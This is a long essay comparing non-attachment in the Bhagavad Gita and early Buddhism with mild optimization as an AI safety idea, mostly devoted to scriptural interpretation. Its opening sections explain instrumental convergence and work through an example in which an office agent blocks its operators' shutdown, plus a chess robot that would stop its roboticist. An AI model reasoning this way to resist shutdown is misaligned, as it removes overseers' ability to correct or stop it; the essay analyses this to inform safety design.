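# Non-attachment to outcomes compared with mild optimization in AI

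## Why an agent that wants a result has a reason to keep running

Non-attachment to outcomes is an ideal about two thousand years old, found in several Indian religious traditions. A person who follows it acts well without craving the results or laying claim to them, and the aim is liberation from suffering. Mild optimization, an idea from the 2010s, is a property that some AI safety researchers would like to build into artificial agents. An agent with this property pursues its goal without pushing for the highest score it could reach, and the aim is to prevent the damage it might do by trying too hard.

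Non-attachment to outcomes and mild optimization look alike, since both seem to involve caring less about results. This likeness bears on a practical problem in AI safety, which is how to make sure that people can switch off an AI agent, a program that takes actions such as running code or sending messages to reach a goal. Researchers worry that such an agent may resist shutdown. Building it not to care about its own survival is a natural remedy but may not be enough, because the agent can still have a reason to keep running that comes from what it is trying to get done. Explaining that reason takes a little decision theory.

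### Expected utility and the maximizer

Decision theorists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The number need not stand for pleasure or for any feeling at all. Since an agent can rarely be sure what its action will lead to, it also has to weigh chances. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome, summed over all outcomes. For an action a and outcomes o:

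EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose one action leads, with equal chances, to an outcome worth 10 or an outcome worth 2. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Another action leads for certain to an outcome worth 5. A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it takes the gamble, although half the time it will end up worse off. It would still gamble if the safe option were worth 5.99, because it acts on any difference in expected utility, however small.

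The usual argument for expecting a machine to behave like this rests on the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Roughly, an agent whose preferences are consistent behaves as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short lecture from March 2008, the AI researcher Omohundro (2009) explained the theorem's appeal with the example of someone with circular preferences, who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Others can also exploit such a person by offering bets that each look attractive but together are certain to lose money. Omohundro expected that a machine able to rewrite its own code would look for weaknesses of this kind and remove them, and so come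 closer to being a maximizer.

### Instrumental convergence

The same lecture introduced a chess-playing robot that has since become a stock example. Its utility function rewards only playing chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so actions that allow this rate very low and actions that prevent it rate high. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that if the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, permanently stopping the roboticist becomes a useful step, and nothing in a utility function about chess counts against murder. The robot protects itself only because it can't play chess without power, not because anyone gave it a wish to live.

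*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can't play once it is off. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. There are exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but Omohundro thought such goals irrelevant to most real systems. Omohundro called tendencies like self-preservation "drives" and listed several others, including acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and resisting changes to one's goal.

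The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only for what it leads to. The agent has a reason to preserve itself if its final goal extends some way into the future and it could help advance that goal by still being around then. Bostrom wrote that designers could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival, and that under a fairly wide range of conditions this agent would still care about survival as a means.

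Bostrom also objected to the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might or might not resist. Most people have no drive to fill out a tax return, but they do it because not doing it would cause trouble for other things they want. An agent can have the same kind of reason to stay switched on, without any fear or longing.

The strength of an agent's reason to keep running depends on its goal. If a goal requires this very agent to run for some length of time, stopping it early logically means the goal is less fully achieved. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes this point without relying on any claim about what most agents would want. Many goals depend less on which agent carries them out. Bostrom noted that software able to copy itself might attach little importance to any single running copy, so long as something with the same goals carried on. The strength of the agent's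 reason to survive is, in effect, the difference between how well the goal would be achieved with the agent and without it. Researchers dispute how much behavior the thesis predicts. Several have tried to prove versions of it as theorems about power-seeking, while Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a thing may serve an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it.

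### A report due by evening

For example, an office agent's only task might be to deliver a report by evening. In the morning it learns that its operators will switch it off at noon. It can allow the shutdown or block it, perhaps by disabling the program that would switch it off.

If the agent allows the shutdown, the probability that the report still gets done is 0.60, because a colleague may finish it. If the agent blocks the shutdown and keeps working, the probability rises to 0.95. The effort and disruption of blocking subtract 0.05 on a scale where a delivered report is worth 1 and a missing one 0.

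| Option | Probability that the report is delivered | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the shutdown | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Block the shutdown | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

A maximizer blocks the shutdown because blocking scores 0.90 and allowing it scores 0.60. It would allow the shutdown if the colleague's chance of success were above 0.90, or if blocking reduced utility by more than 0.35. The table omits the operators' reasons for the shutdown. They may have found a fault in the agent or need the computer for something else, but these reasons don't affect the agent's choice unless someone writes them into the utility function. A designer could add a penalty for disobeying, which would have to exceed 0.30 here, but the required penalty grows with the stakes. If the report were worth 10 instead of 1 and blocking still reduced utility by 0.05, the penalty would have to exceed 3.45.

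### Attachment to self and attachment to results

The agent in this example doesn't value continuing to run for its own sake. Suppose it also gets a bonus, k, for still running in the evening, whatever happens to the report. Blocking the shutdown is then worth 0.90 + k, and allowing it is still worth 0.60.

The bonus k represents attachment to self, which means valuing one's own continuation for its own sake. The remaining 0.30 comes from the report and represents attachment to results. Either attachment alone can produce resistance. An agent that cares nothing about the report will block whenever k is greater than the 0.05 it loses by blocking, and an agent with k = 0 will still block because of the report.

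A machine might come to have something like k in several ways. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats self-preservation mainly as a means to other goals, but also describes people installing it on purpose. Some of them would be happy to see AI replace humanity, while others would like a more human-like machine to talk to. Language models may also pick it up from their human-written training text, which is full of the human instinct to survive. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, thinks this is the most likely source of the self-preserving behavior that experimenters have seen so far.

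Mao's remedy is to build systems that are indifferent to their own continuation, and the paper defines this exactly. Take two states of the world, s and s′, that differ only in whether the agent is operating. Let U be the agent's utility and G the degree to which its goal is achieved. The agent is existentially indifferent if, for every such pair,

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′).

Being switched on may matter to the agent only as much as it matters to the goal. In the office example, this sets k to zero but leaves the 0.30 unchanged. Mao accepts the general point that an agent that correctly judges itself better for the goal than the available replacement may act on that judgment without violating the definition. So an existentially indifferent office agent would still block the shutdown. Mao says elsewhere in the paper that such a system would have no instrumental basis for resistance, but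 that conclusion depends on a further constraint, which bars the system from reasoning about its own existence as a means to anything. The definition also doesn't apply directly to current language models, which, as Mao acknowledges, have no explicit utility function.

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes the observed resistance to the pursuit of goals, combined with access to tools and awareness of the situation, and rejects survival instinct as the explanation. The disagreement with Mao matters in practice because training a model to let go of itself could remove most of the behavior if it is mostly an inherited instinct, but would leave the main cause in place if it comes mostly from the task.

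"Attachment to results" can mean three different things: feeling distress or craving about an outcome, laying claim to its benefits, or choosing actions only for the outcome they bring about. A maximizer is attached in the third sense by definition, but it need not be attached in the other two. The table would be the same if the office agent felt nothing about the report and gained nothing from it.

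### Holding results lightly

Mild optimization is meant to change how an agent chooses. The wiki article *Mild optimization* explains the idea through a request to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car and stops. A maximizer might not, even if its utility function gives no credit for a second car, because a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing at least one pink car beats a plan with a 0.999 chance, and there may always be another precaution that raises the chance further. Similarly, the office agent has a modest goal, a single report, yet it blocks its operators to raise the probability of achieving it. Proposals for milder agents include satisficers, which accept any option above a set threshold, and quantilizers, which pick at random from the better actions that a trusted source might take.

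The Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, is a dialogue between the god Krishna and the warrior Arjuna, who does not want to fight. Krishna tells him, in Lehtonen's summary, that human beings have a right to their actions but not to the results, good or bad, and so should not desire results. Arjuna must still act. Later writers call this ideal nishkama karma, action without desire for its fruits, a term the Gita does not use. Explanations differ on how much it asks a person to give up. Lehtonen defines it as action without any expectation of reward or result. Clemson News' *What the ancient Indian text Bhagavad Gita can teach* offers a gentler version for working life, which is to do one's job as well as possible without worrying too much about how it affects one's career. That version would not stop an office agent from blocking the shutdown, because the agent has no career to worry about.

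Buddhist teaching warns against grasping (*upadana* in Pali), which is clinging to a thing, a view or a self. Grasping grows out of craving (*tanha*). Baker's *Buddhism and Utilitarianism* notes that Buddhist thought is very diverse, and starts with the early tradition, whose discourses are preserved in the Pali Nikayas. The teaching is relevant to shutdown because it asks people to stop clinging both to what they want and to themselves, so it might reduce both the 0.30 and k.

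Searches found no published work that compares religious non-attachment with satisficers or quantilizers, though some writers have come close. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the Buddhist idea of emptiness into AI systems, so that a system treats its goals as approximate and dependent on context. It compares a badly aligned AI to a climber so set on the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured person on the way up. The proposal concerns how rigidly a system holds its goal, which is not quite the same as how hard it pushes for the top score. In *Notes on equanimity from the inside*, which is about a human mind, a meditator reports that equanimity brought on a different stance toward maximization, but is unsure how far to trust it. In a 2017 conversation published by the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, Omohundro discussed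 AI with Nikki Mirghafori, an AI scientist and Buddhist teacher, but they talked about karma and intention, not about letting go of results.

The direct comparison is therefore this report's own analysis, as are the office example, its numbers and the division of attachment to results into three kinds. Separate literatures cover the religious teachings, the formal definitions of mild agents and the experiments on language models.

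## What the Bhagavad Gita asks the agent to give up

### Arjuna's refusal

The Bhagavad Gita is a 700-verse poem that makes up a small part of the Mahabharata, one of the two major Sanskrit epics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Bhagavad Gītā* dates the epic to around the start of the Common Era. Two branches of a royal family, the Pandavas and the Kauravas, are about to go to war over a kingdom. The Pandavas lost the kingdom in a game of dice and accepted thirteen years of exile, after which the Kauravas broke their promise to give it back. Arjuna, the finest warrior among the Pandavas, stands in his chariot between the two armies and sees relatives, friends and teachers in the enemy ranks. He puts down his bow and tells Krishna, his charioteer, that he will not fight.

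Arjuna shows a great deal of attachment to results and little to himself. He refuses to fight mostly because of what the battle would cause. He would have to kill the very people for whose sake anyone would want a kingdom. So many deaths would ruin families and the social order with them. He and his brothers would be guilty, and he could not enjoy a victory won this way. He does not refuse out of fear for his own life. In a passage from the first chapter that Brodbeck quotes in *The Bhagavadgītā's determinism and world literature*, Arjuna says it would be better for him if the Kauravas killed him unarmed and unresisting.

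*The Bhagavad Gita's Ethical Syncretism* (Majithia, 2015) describes Arjuna's position as a conflict between duties. The poem assumes a society of four hereditary classes, in which each person has a *svadharma*, a personal duty set by class and stage of life. Arjuna belongs to the warrior class, so his svadharma is to fight. But everyone also has duties as a human being, and killing one's family and teachers seems to violate them. Arjuna sees no choice free of wrongdoing. He asks Krishna, a god in human form, to teach him, and Krishna's answer takes up most of the poem.

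### The verses on action and its fruits

Krishna tells Arjuna that the innermost self never changes and cannot die, and that a warrior's duty is to fight in a just war. He then turns to results in verse 2.47, which begins, in the Georg Feuerstein translation that Lehtonen uses, "In action alone is your rightful-interest (adhikāra), never in [its] fruit." The Sanskrit word for fruit, *phala*, can mean the result of an act or the reward for it, and translators differ over which to choose. Krishna then tells Arjuna not to make the fruit his motive and not to become attached to inaction.

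Just before this verse, Krishna criticizes people who follow the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, to gain heaven, power and enjoyment. Majithia infers that the fruits in the verse are the ones that come to the person acting. Arjuna has been thinking about such fruits himself, and has talked about the kingdom and pleasures he might win and the sin and unhappiness he might suffer.

In verse 2.48 Krishna tells Arjuna to act without attachment and to remain the same in success and failure. He calls this evenness of mind yoga, which here means a discipline of mind and conduct. In 2.50 he says that a disciplined person leaves behind both good and bad deeds, and he describes yoga as skill in action. In Hindu thought, deeds of either kind normally tie a person to further rebirths, so the skill seems to lie at least partly in acting without becoming tied in this way. Readers today may take "skill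 in action" as praise for doing a job well, but 2.50 alone can't show that Krishna wants Arjuna to fight well.

In the third chapter, Krishna explains what an unattached person acts for. He says always to do, without attachment, the deed that has to be done (3.19), and gives the example of King Janaka, who reached perfection through action and not by withdrawing from the world (3.20). He then contrasts the unwise, who act out of attachment, with the wise, who should act without it for the sake of *lokasamgraha* (3.25). The word literally means the holding together of the world and is often translated as the world's welfare. Feuerstein's translation has the wise person "desiring" to accomplish this, while Winthrop Sargeant's, which Majithia uses, has "intending". The difference matters because 3.25 looks like an instruction to want something.

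### Three ways to read the teaching

These verses support at least three accounts of what Arjuna should give up, each matching one of the three meanings of attachment to results.

Verse 2.48 most directly supports the reading that Arjuna should give up distress. In 3.30 Krishna likewise tells him to fight once his "fever-of-anxiety" has departed. A person could give up distress and still choose between actions by comparing their likely results. A general who expects to lose a thousand soldiers by one route and two thousand by another can take the first route calmly or in anguish, and calm changes the choice only if anguish was distorting it. Anguish may have distorted Arjuna's choice, since he reports that his limbs are weak, his mouth is dry and his mind is wandering. Majithia finds two stages in the training that Krishna recommends. At first a person still feels the pull of desirable things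 but controls it, and later the person loses even the taste for them.

On another reading, Arjuna should give up any claim to benefit from what he does. Lehtonen attributes a version of this to the philosopher Sandeep Sreekumar, who holds that the agent must let go of every consequence that serves the agent's own advantage, directly or indirectly. Good results for other people still count as reasons to act. Lehtonen would include credit among the things given up, because people who act in this spirit don't think they own the outcome or deserve praise for it. This reading changes how a person chooses, as Majithia shows with Krishna's remarks on giving gifts. Someone who hopes for a return may give too much or too little, depending on what the recipient can offer, while someone without that hope can consider whether the time, place and recipient are right.

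The third reading goes further, with Arjuna fighting because it is his duty, whatever the outcome. This is act-based choice, which means choosing an action for the kind of action it is rather than for its results. Krishna supports it by repeatedly appealing to svadharma, a person's own duty. In verses 3.35 and 18.47 he says that people should do their own duty, even badly, rather than someone else's well. Birth, scripture and stage of life determine that duty. Majithia notes that consequences can still help a person work out how to carry out a duty, such as when and where to give a gift, without being the reason for doing it.

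The differences show up when the readings are applied to what Arjuna might weigh before the battle.

| Consideration | Giving up distress | Giving up claims to benefit | Choosing by duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kingdom and its pleasures for himself | May count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Guilt and unhappiness for himself | May count | Does not count | Does not count |
| The deaths of relatives and teachers | May count | May count | Does not decide |
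| The warrior's duty to fight | May count | May count | Decides |

Only the duty reading settles by itself whether Arjuna should fight. If he merely calms down, or stops asking what he stands to gain or lose, he may still conclude that too many people will die. Detachment also rules out little. Majithia discusses the worry that someone could commit a crime with perfect detachment, and replies that Krishna asks for detached performance of duty, which excludes crime. This reply works only because the duties come from a source other than detachment, since giving up the fruits of action does not tell a person which action to take.

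The economist Harald Wiese (2016), in *A decision theorist's Bhagavad Gita*, compares Krishna's position to the Rational Shortlist Method, in which a person narrows the options by one standard and then chooses among those that remain by another. If duty is the first standard, Arjuna rules out withdrawing from the battle before he compares results. He can still compare them when deciding how to fight.

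### Acting without desire

Krishna sometimes asks Arjuna to give up more than the fruits of action, telling him to act without longing, having abandoned all desires. Many philosophers think this is impossible. On a view associated with David Hume, every action needs a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. Keating (2013), in a review of *Desire and Motivation in Indian Philosophy*, gives the example of working in an office because of a desire to finish the review and a belief that the office will be quiet enough. The belief would not motivate Keating to go there without the desire. Scholars who accept this view usually conclude that Krishna can't mean what he says and wants Arjuna to give up only certain desires.

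The philosopher Christopher Framarin thinks Krishna literally means that a person should give up all desire. He examines several proposals for which desires a person may keep and finds problems with each. One allows only the desire for *moksha*, liberation from the cycle of rebirth. Framarin objects that its defenders have no consistent test for which desires are permissible, and that the tests they offer would rule out the desire for moksha too.

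Another proposal forbids only selfish desires. If "selfish" means any desire for one's own good, the rule is too strict, because an enlightened sage would surely treat their own wound. If it means wanting more than one's share, the rule misses some of the conduct it should prevent. For example, a child who takes a bigger piece of cake than a sibling may simply want cake, with no wish to have more than the sibling.

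A third proposal forbids only desires that a person feels strongly. Framarin replies that this rule would forbid all desires, because desires in general dispose people to feel joy or disappointment at how things turn out. On Framarin's account, acting requires a purpose but not a desire. *The Desire You Are Required to Get Rid of* (Framarin, 2006) draws the same distinction between goals and desires. Keating gives the example of a worshipper whose purpose is to fulfil a scriptural command and who believes that a certain fire sacrifice will fulfil it. On the view that Framarin finds in an ancient law code, this worshipper may desire to perform the sacrifice, which is the means, without desiring the end. In other texts Framarin finds a calm kind of purpose that involves no desire at all.

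Lehtonen doubts that the Gita asks for action without any desire. Such action would make people like automata, which is hard to reconcile with Krishna giving Arjuna advice and expecting him to think about it. Lehtonen also points out that people who intend to do their duty, and know what would fulfil it, are acting deliberately and for a purpose, so their action isn't desireless in any absolute sense. But Framarin's reading keeps purposes, which makes the objection about automata much weaker. Like Framarin, Briggs (2008) concludes in *Freedom and desire in the Bhagavad Gītā* that the Gita's theory of action does not make desire necessary. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a calm purpose counts as a desire.

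The label matters less than the purpose in determining what Arjuna gives up. Someone with a purpose still prefers one outcome to another and looks for ways to reach it. Framarin's desireless agent no longer tends to be elated or crushed by the result, as the first of the three readings demands. Whether the agent also stops choosing actions for their results depends on the purpose. A warrior who aims to do his duty chooses differently from one who aims to win a kingdom, even if neither feels any craving.

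### Brodbeck's charge that Krishna is bluffing

The arguments so far assume that Arjuna has a choice to make. Simon Brodbeck, a scholar of Sanskrit epic, argued in the 2004 article "Calling Krsna's Bluff" that he does not. According to Lehtonen, the article holds that Krishna believes everything happens inevitably but does not try to convince Arjuna of this. Krishna lets Arjuna think he has a choice, appeals to his duty as a warrior, and so presents as virtuous something that was going to happen anyway.

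Several verses support the determinist reading. Krishna says in 3.27 that nature performs all actions and that only a person deluded by ego thinks "I am the doer". In chapter 11 he reveals himself in divine form, and Arjuna sees the warriors of both armies rushing into his mouths to be crushed. Krishna says he has already doomed them, that they will die even without Arjuna, and that Arjuna should be his instrument. In 18.59–60 he warns that resolving not to fight would be useless because Arjuna's own nature would force him into battle. In a later chapter, Brodbeck compares Arjuna to a tossed coin, whose landing is determined by forces and circumstances.

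On this interpretation, Arjuna gives up the fruits and also the belief that he is the author of his actions. This is different from giving up the wish to survive, since a person could stop claiming authorship and still want to live. The interpretation also makes the duty reading of little use as a method of choosing. If nature will make Arjuna fight in any case, Krishna's advice can change only how he understands and experiences what he does.

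Other scholars find room for choice. Briggs points to verse 13.22, which describes the self as one who consents, and argues that consenting is an exercise of agency. Brodbeck thinks this stretches the text. Majithia relies instead on 18.13–15, where Krishna lists five factors in every action: the body, the agent, the organs, various activities and providence. The agent is only one of the five, so Arjuna's choice is limited but real. Brodbeck acknowledges that the opposing view has a difficulty too, because Krishna keeps telling Arjuna to stand up and fight, and such commands seem addressed to someone who could do otherwise.

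The determinist verses are too explicit to dismiss, but Majithia's reading fits the conversation better. Over 18 chapters, Krishna gives Arjuna reasons, corrects his mistakes and invites questions. Krishna could be bluffing, but then most of what he says about duty and self-discipline would be only for effect.

### The welfare of the world

Verse 3.25 poses a different problem for the duty reading, because if the wise act to hold the world together, they are acting for a result.

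Sreekumar takes this to show that Krishna is a kind of rule-consequentialist, someone who judges an action by whether it follows the rules that would have the best consequences if everyone followed them. On this view, Krishna's rules are the duties of each class and stage of life, and they are good rules because they lead to liberation and the common good. Someone following them doesn't need to calculate consequences and should ignore personal advantage, even though the rules exist for the sake of their results.

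Majithia reaches a similar position by separating how people should do their duty from why it is their duty. They should do it without thinking of what they will gain. It is their duty because doing it maintains a social order in which everyone can eventually reach liberation. The agent needn't think about this justification in ordinary cases. When duties conflict, as Arjuna's do, the agent must ask directly which action would serve the world's welfare. Majithia supposes that Krishna wants Arjuna to fight because the world would otherwise be worse off, perhaps because the Pandavas can't win without him or because his withdrawal would set a terrible precedent.

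Lehtonen once held a similar view but now doubts it. Arjuna already cares about the common good, which is partly why he refuses to fight. If the warriors will die whatever he does, as Krishna tells him in chapter 11, it is hard to see how his fighting helps anyone. Lehtonen thinks Krishna knows his appeal to the world's welfare is weak and makes it to prompt further questions.

Lehtonen's own proposal uses the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's distinction between the result of an act and its consequences. The result of opening a window is that the window is open, and without that result nobody has opened a window. Fresh air coming in is a consequence. On this reading, Krishna advises concentrating on the act and the change that belongs to it rather than on further effects. A gymnast can similarly concentrate on the routine rather than the judges' scores.

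Lehtonen acknowledges that this works less well for activities done only to make a product, such as building a house. It also depends on how one describes the act. Von Wright observed that the same event can be a result or a consequence, depending on what the agent intends. If someone opens the window to air the room, fresh air becomes the result. Similarly, Arjuna's act could be described as shooting an arrow, defeating the Kauravas or holding the world together, and each description makes a different outcome part of the act. He therefore has to decide what he is doing before he can use the distinction to work out which outcomes to ignore.

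Liberation raises a further difficulty, because someone who acts without attachment in order to be liberated appears to be after the greatest fruit of all. Majithia answers that the everyday self, made up of body and mind, acts and wants things, while liberation belongs to the unchanging higher self, so the everyday self isn't seeking a benefit for itself. This answer will satisfy only readers who accept the division between the two selves. Lehtonen allows that the doubt may never go away completely.

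The most natural reading of 3.25 is that Krishna brings an aim back in. This reading rules out the strictest duty reading, on which no consequence matters, unless one assumes, as Lehtonen does, that Krishna does not fully mean what he says. The verse fits easily with giving up distress and claims to benefit, since a person can work for the welfare of the world calmly and without a share in the reward.

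### Sen's defense of Arjuna

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks Arjuna had the stronger argument. Sen used the dialogue to criticize ethical theories based purely on duty in *Consequential Evaluation and Practical Reason* (2000), and returned to it in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). In a 2001 letter to The New York Review of Books, Sen summarized Arjuna's argument that duty cannot override our love of humanity or the need to consider what our actions will cause.

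Anderson (2012), in *Sen and the Bhagavad Gita*, sets out the three principles that Sen finds in Arjuna's speeches: what happens to the world matters, and human lives matter especially; people are responsible for the results of their choices; and people have particular obligations to those close to them. Because of the third principle, it matters to Arjuna that he would be killing his own relatives and teachers. Sen therefore counts who did what to whom as part of an outcome, as well as how many people are alive at the end.

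Anderson thinks Sen gives Arjuna too much credit. Drawing on Mohandas Gandhi's commentary, Anderson notes that Arjuna had fought many battles, some of them against relatives, without objecting. Now he is troubled by which people he has to kill, and he worries more about the sin he will incur than about their suffering. He is also in no state to reason. He is weeping and trembling, says his mind is confused, and asks Krishna to correct him.

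These remarks are about Arjuna's motives, but a frightened or selfish person can still give a good argument. A reply to Anderson, *The Bhagavadgītā, Sen, and Anderson* (2015), argues that Arjuna's reasons are cogent and that Krishna's arguments are incomplete and unconvincing. Anderson's more important argument is therefore about consequences. The battle will take place whether or not Arjuna joins it. If he leaves, Gandhi argued, the Kauravas will destroy the Pandava army and keep the kingdom. At least as many people will die, and the unjust side will win.

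Preventing a Kaurava victory may be a good reason to fight, but this argument accepts Sen's main point, because it answers Arjuna with a better estimate of the results. It also conflicts with chapter 11, where Krishna says that the opposing warriors will die even without Arjuna, which implies that the Kauravas would not win if he refused to fight. Moreover, a god has shown Arjuna the future. Someone facing a war without such a vision would have much better grounds for Arjuna's original worry.

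Gandhi replied differently, by denying that Krishna recommends war. In *Anasakti Yoga*, whose title means the discipline of non-attachment, he read the battle as the struggle in every human heart. He also thought that non-attachment leads to non-violence. In Desai's *The Gita according to Gandhi*, the English version of the commentary, he argues that every lie or act of violence comes from a desire to attain some cherished end, so a person who does not desire the fruit of action is not tempted to lie or do harm.

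This claim is as much about psychology as scripture, and it is plausible for violence used as a means. Someone who would kill for a throne has no motive to do so once they stop wanting it. But the claim does not cover violence that a person regards as a duty. On a literal reading, Arjuna is such a case, since he loses his attachment and then goes to war. Gandhi conceded that the poem's author did not write it to establish non-violence. Brodbeck reads the poem as part of the Mahabharata, where the gods have planned the war to relieve the Earth of its burden, and concludes that the Gita supports the war.

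Sen's objection therefore holds against the strict duty reading. It has less force against the other two readings, because Arjuna could give up his distress, and his concern with his own guilt and happiness, and still give full weight to the deaths.

### Fighting without holding back

Arjuna makes no less effort under any of these interpretations. The last clause of 2.47 warns him against attachment to inaction, since he could wrongly conclude that if results are none of his business, he might as well put down his bow, as he has just done. Krishna treats that as another form of attachment. In 6.1 he says that the true renouncer is the person who does what has to be done, regardless of its fruit, and not the one who does nothing. Lehtonen warns that giving up fruits could still make people passive if they need expectations about results to choose between actions. Krishna's remedy is duty,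 which gives them something definite to do.

Majithia distinguishes caring whether an action succeeds from trying to perform it as well as one can. Arjuna should be concerned with his action, which includes the quality of his effort, but not with its fruits, which include success and failure. When Krishna prefers one's own duty done badly to another's done well, he is telling people not to exchange their role for one that suits them better, not recommending that they perform their own badly.

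The clearest statement is in chapter 18, where Krishna describes the best kind of agent as free from attachment, unmoved by success or failure, and full of resolve and energy (18.26). He lists laziness, despondency and procrastination among the faults of the worst kind (18.28).

There is also a practical reason to expect non-attachment to go together with trying to win. In the second chapter Krishna warns that undisciplined senses and emotions can carry away a person's judgment, and a warrior whose hands are shaking with grief will not shoot straight. In another of Lehtonen's examples, an archer who thinks about aiming instead of the score still aims at the center of the target. Krishna tells Arjuna to conquer his enemies and promises him victory. By the end of the poem Arjuna says his doubts have gone and he will do as Krishna says, which means fighting to win.

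## What Buddhist teaching means by not grasping

The Buddha, who lived in northern India around the fifth century BCE, began with why people suffer and how they can stop, a different problem from the Gita's. He answered with four truths: life involves suffering (*dukkha*), craving causes suffering, suffering can end, and an eightfold path of conduct, meditation and understanding leads to that end. Webster (2005), in *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon*, calls it an oversimplification to say that the Buddha condemned all wanting. The Pali Canon, the oldest complete collection of his discourses, has many words for wanting, but English translators have often used "desire" for several of them, which makes it easy to read him that way.

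### Craving, grasping and the wish to act

Craving (*tanha*) is the kind of wanting that the Buddha blamed for suffering. In a discourse on causation in the *Saṁyutta Nikāya* (dhamma.gift), he divides it into craving for sights, sounds, smells, tastes, things touched and mental phenomena. An old commentary explains grasping (*upadana*) as holding tightly, and the Buddha lists four things people grasp: sensual pleasures, views, rules and vows, and a doctrine of self.

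Both belong to a chain of twelve links, each of which is a condition for the next:

ignorance → volitional formations → consciousness → name-and-form (mind and body) → the six senses → contact → feeling → craving → grasping → existence → birth → aging and death

The middle of the chain describes a familiar sequence in which a person sees or hears something, has a pleasant or unpleasant feeling about it, craves more or less of it, and then clings. The later links concern rebirth, and the last one brings sorrow and despair as well as death. The first link, ignorance, means not knowing the four truths. If ignorance ends, everything that depends on it ends too.

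According to the notes on the dhamma.gift page, belief in a self is one form of grasping, so it depends on craving, which depends on ignorance. Popular accounts often mistake this belief for ignorance itself. On the notes' account, a person could hardly let go of the self while still craving everything else, because the craving would keep producing the grasping.

Attachment to self, in the sense of valuing one's own continuation, is closer to craving for being than to believing in a self. Craving for being appears in a long canonical list of forms of greed that Webster translates, and so does craving for non-being. Someone who has stopped craving is therefore not eager to die or disappear.

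Webster also discusses a version of the chain concerning property. In it, craving leads to searching, searching to getting, and getting, through attachment, to possessiveness, avarice and the guarding of possessions. Guarding then leads to arguments and fights. People in this sequence become aggressive because they are protecting what they at first only wanted.

The Abhidhamma, the part of the canon that analyzes the mind, treats the wish to act (*chanda*) as a mental factor that is good or bad depending on the other factors present. It can be a wish for sensual pleasure, which is bad, or for liberation, which is good. Buddhadhamma's *The Buddhist Teachings on Desire* likewise describes craving as only one form of desire and a positive form as essential to practice. According to an article on vipassana.info, nobody could act out of kindness or compassion without wholesome chanda. Webster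 thinks even the Buddha may have had chanda, since compassion moved him to teach.

Equanimity (*upekkha*) is evenness of mind toward pleasant and unpleasant things. Webster places it midway between passion, which pulls an object closer, and hatred, which pushes it away. Buddhists cultivate it in meditation along with three other attitudes, loving-kindness, compassion and joy at other people's happiness, so it can't mean indifference to how others fare. A person with equanimity can also act urgently. Webster gives the example of a pan of oil catching fire on the stove. A calm cook lays a wet towel over the pan, while a panicking one might try to throw the pan into the sink.

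These definitions mainly cover two of the three meanings of attachment to results, craving or distress about an outcome and laying claim to it. They don't forbid choosing an action for its results. The Buddha recommended the eightfold path as a means to an end.

### The walk to the park

In Reading Faithfully's *The Brahmin Uṇṇābha*, translated by Bhikkhu Sujato, a brahmin (a member of the priestly class) named Unnabha asks the Buddha's attendant Ananda what the religious life is for. Ananda says it is for giving up desire. When Unnabha asks how, Ananda describes four practices of concentration, based on desire, energy, mind and inquiry. Unnabha objects that the path must then be endless, since nobody can give up desire by means of desire.

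The Pali text uses the word chanda both for the thing to give up and for the method of giving it up. Sujato translates the first as "desire" and the second as "enthusiasm", which makes the objection harder to see. Thanissaro uses "desire" for both in his translation, *Brahmana Sutta*.

Ananda replies by asking whether Unnabha ever wanted to walk to the park, and whether that desire faded when he got there. Unnabha says it did, along with the energy he had put into going, the idea of going and any inquiry he had made about it. Ananda says that an arahant, a person who has reached full liberation, likewise wanted liberation only until reaching it. Unnabha agrees that the path has an end.

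The desire in this example is harmless because a person can finish the goal. Unnabha doesn't need to hold it loosely or care less about reaching the park, and Ananda never suggests that he should. Ananda doesn't say what happens if someone locks the gate. A man who still wants to get in may look for another way, and the dialogue contains no reason for him to turn back. The example also depends on Unnabha knowing when he has arrived. If he kept checking whether this was really the park, he would still have something to do.

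### Must one desire to end desire?

Three philosophers revisited Unnabha's objection in the journal *Philosophy East and West*. Herman's 1979 paper, *A Solution to the Paradox of Desire in Buddhism*, distinguished three desires. Desire 1 is the desire to have no desires. Desire 2 covers the ordinary lusts, cravings and needs that a Buddhist wants to be rid of. Desire 3 is any further desire that comes from wanting to be rid of them. Herman argued that desires 1 and 3 are just more of desire 2, so anyone who sets out to end desire will always have some left.

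Herman thought this was good news, because a person who fully understands that there is no way out stops trying, and this "letting go" is, or leads to, nirvana, the Buddhist goal of release from craving and suffering. The texts and exercises still matter because they bring the person to see that none of them can work. Herman traced the idea to Madhyamaka, an Indian school of Buddhist philosophy, and saw Zen as its later development.

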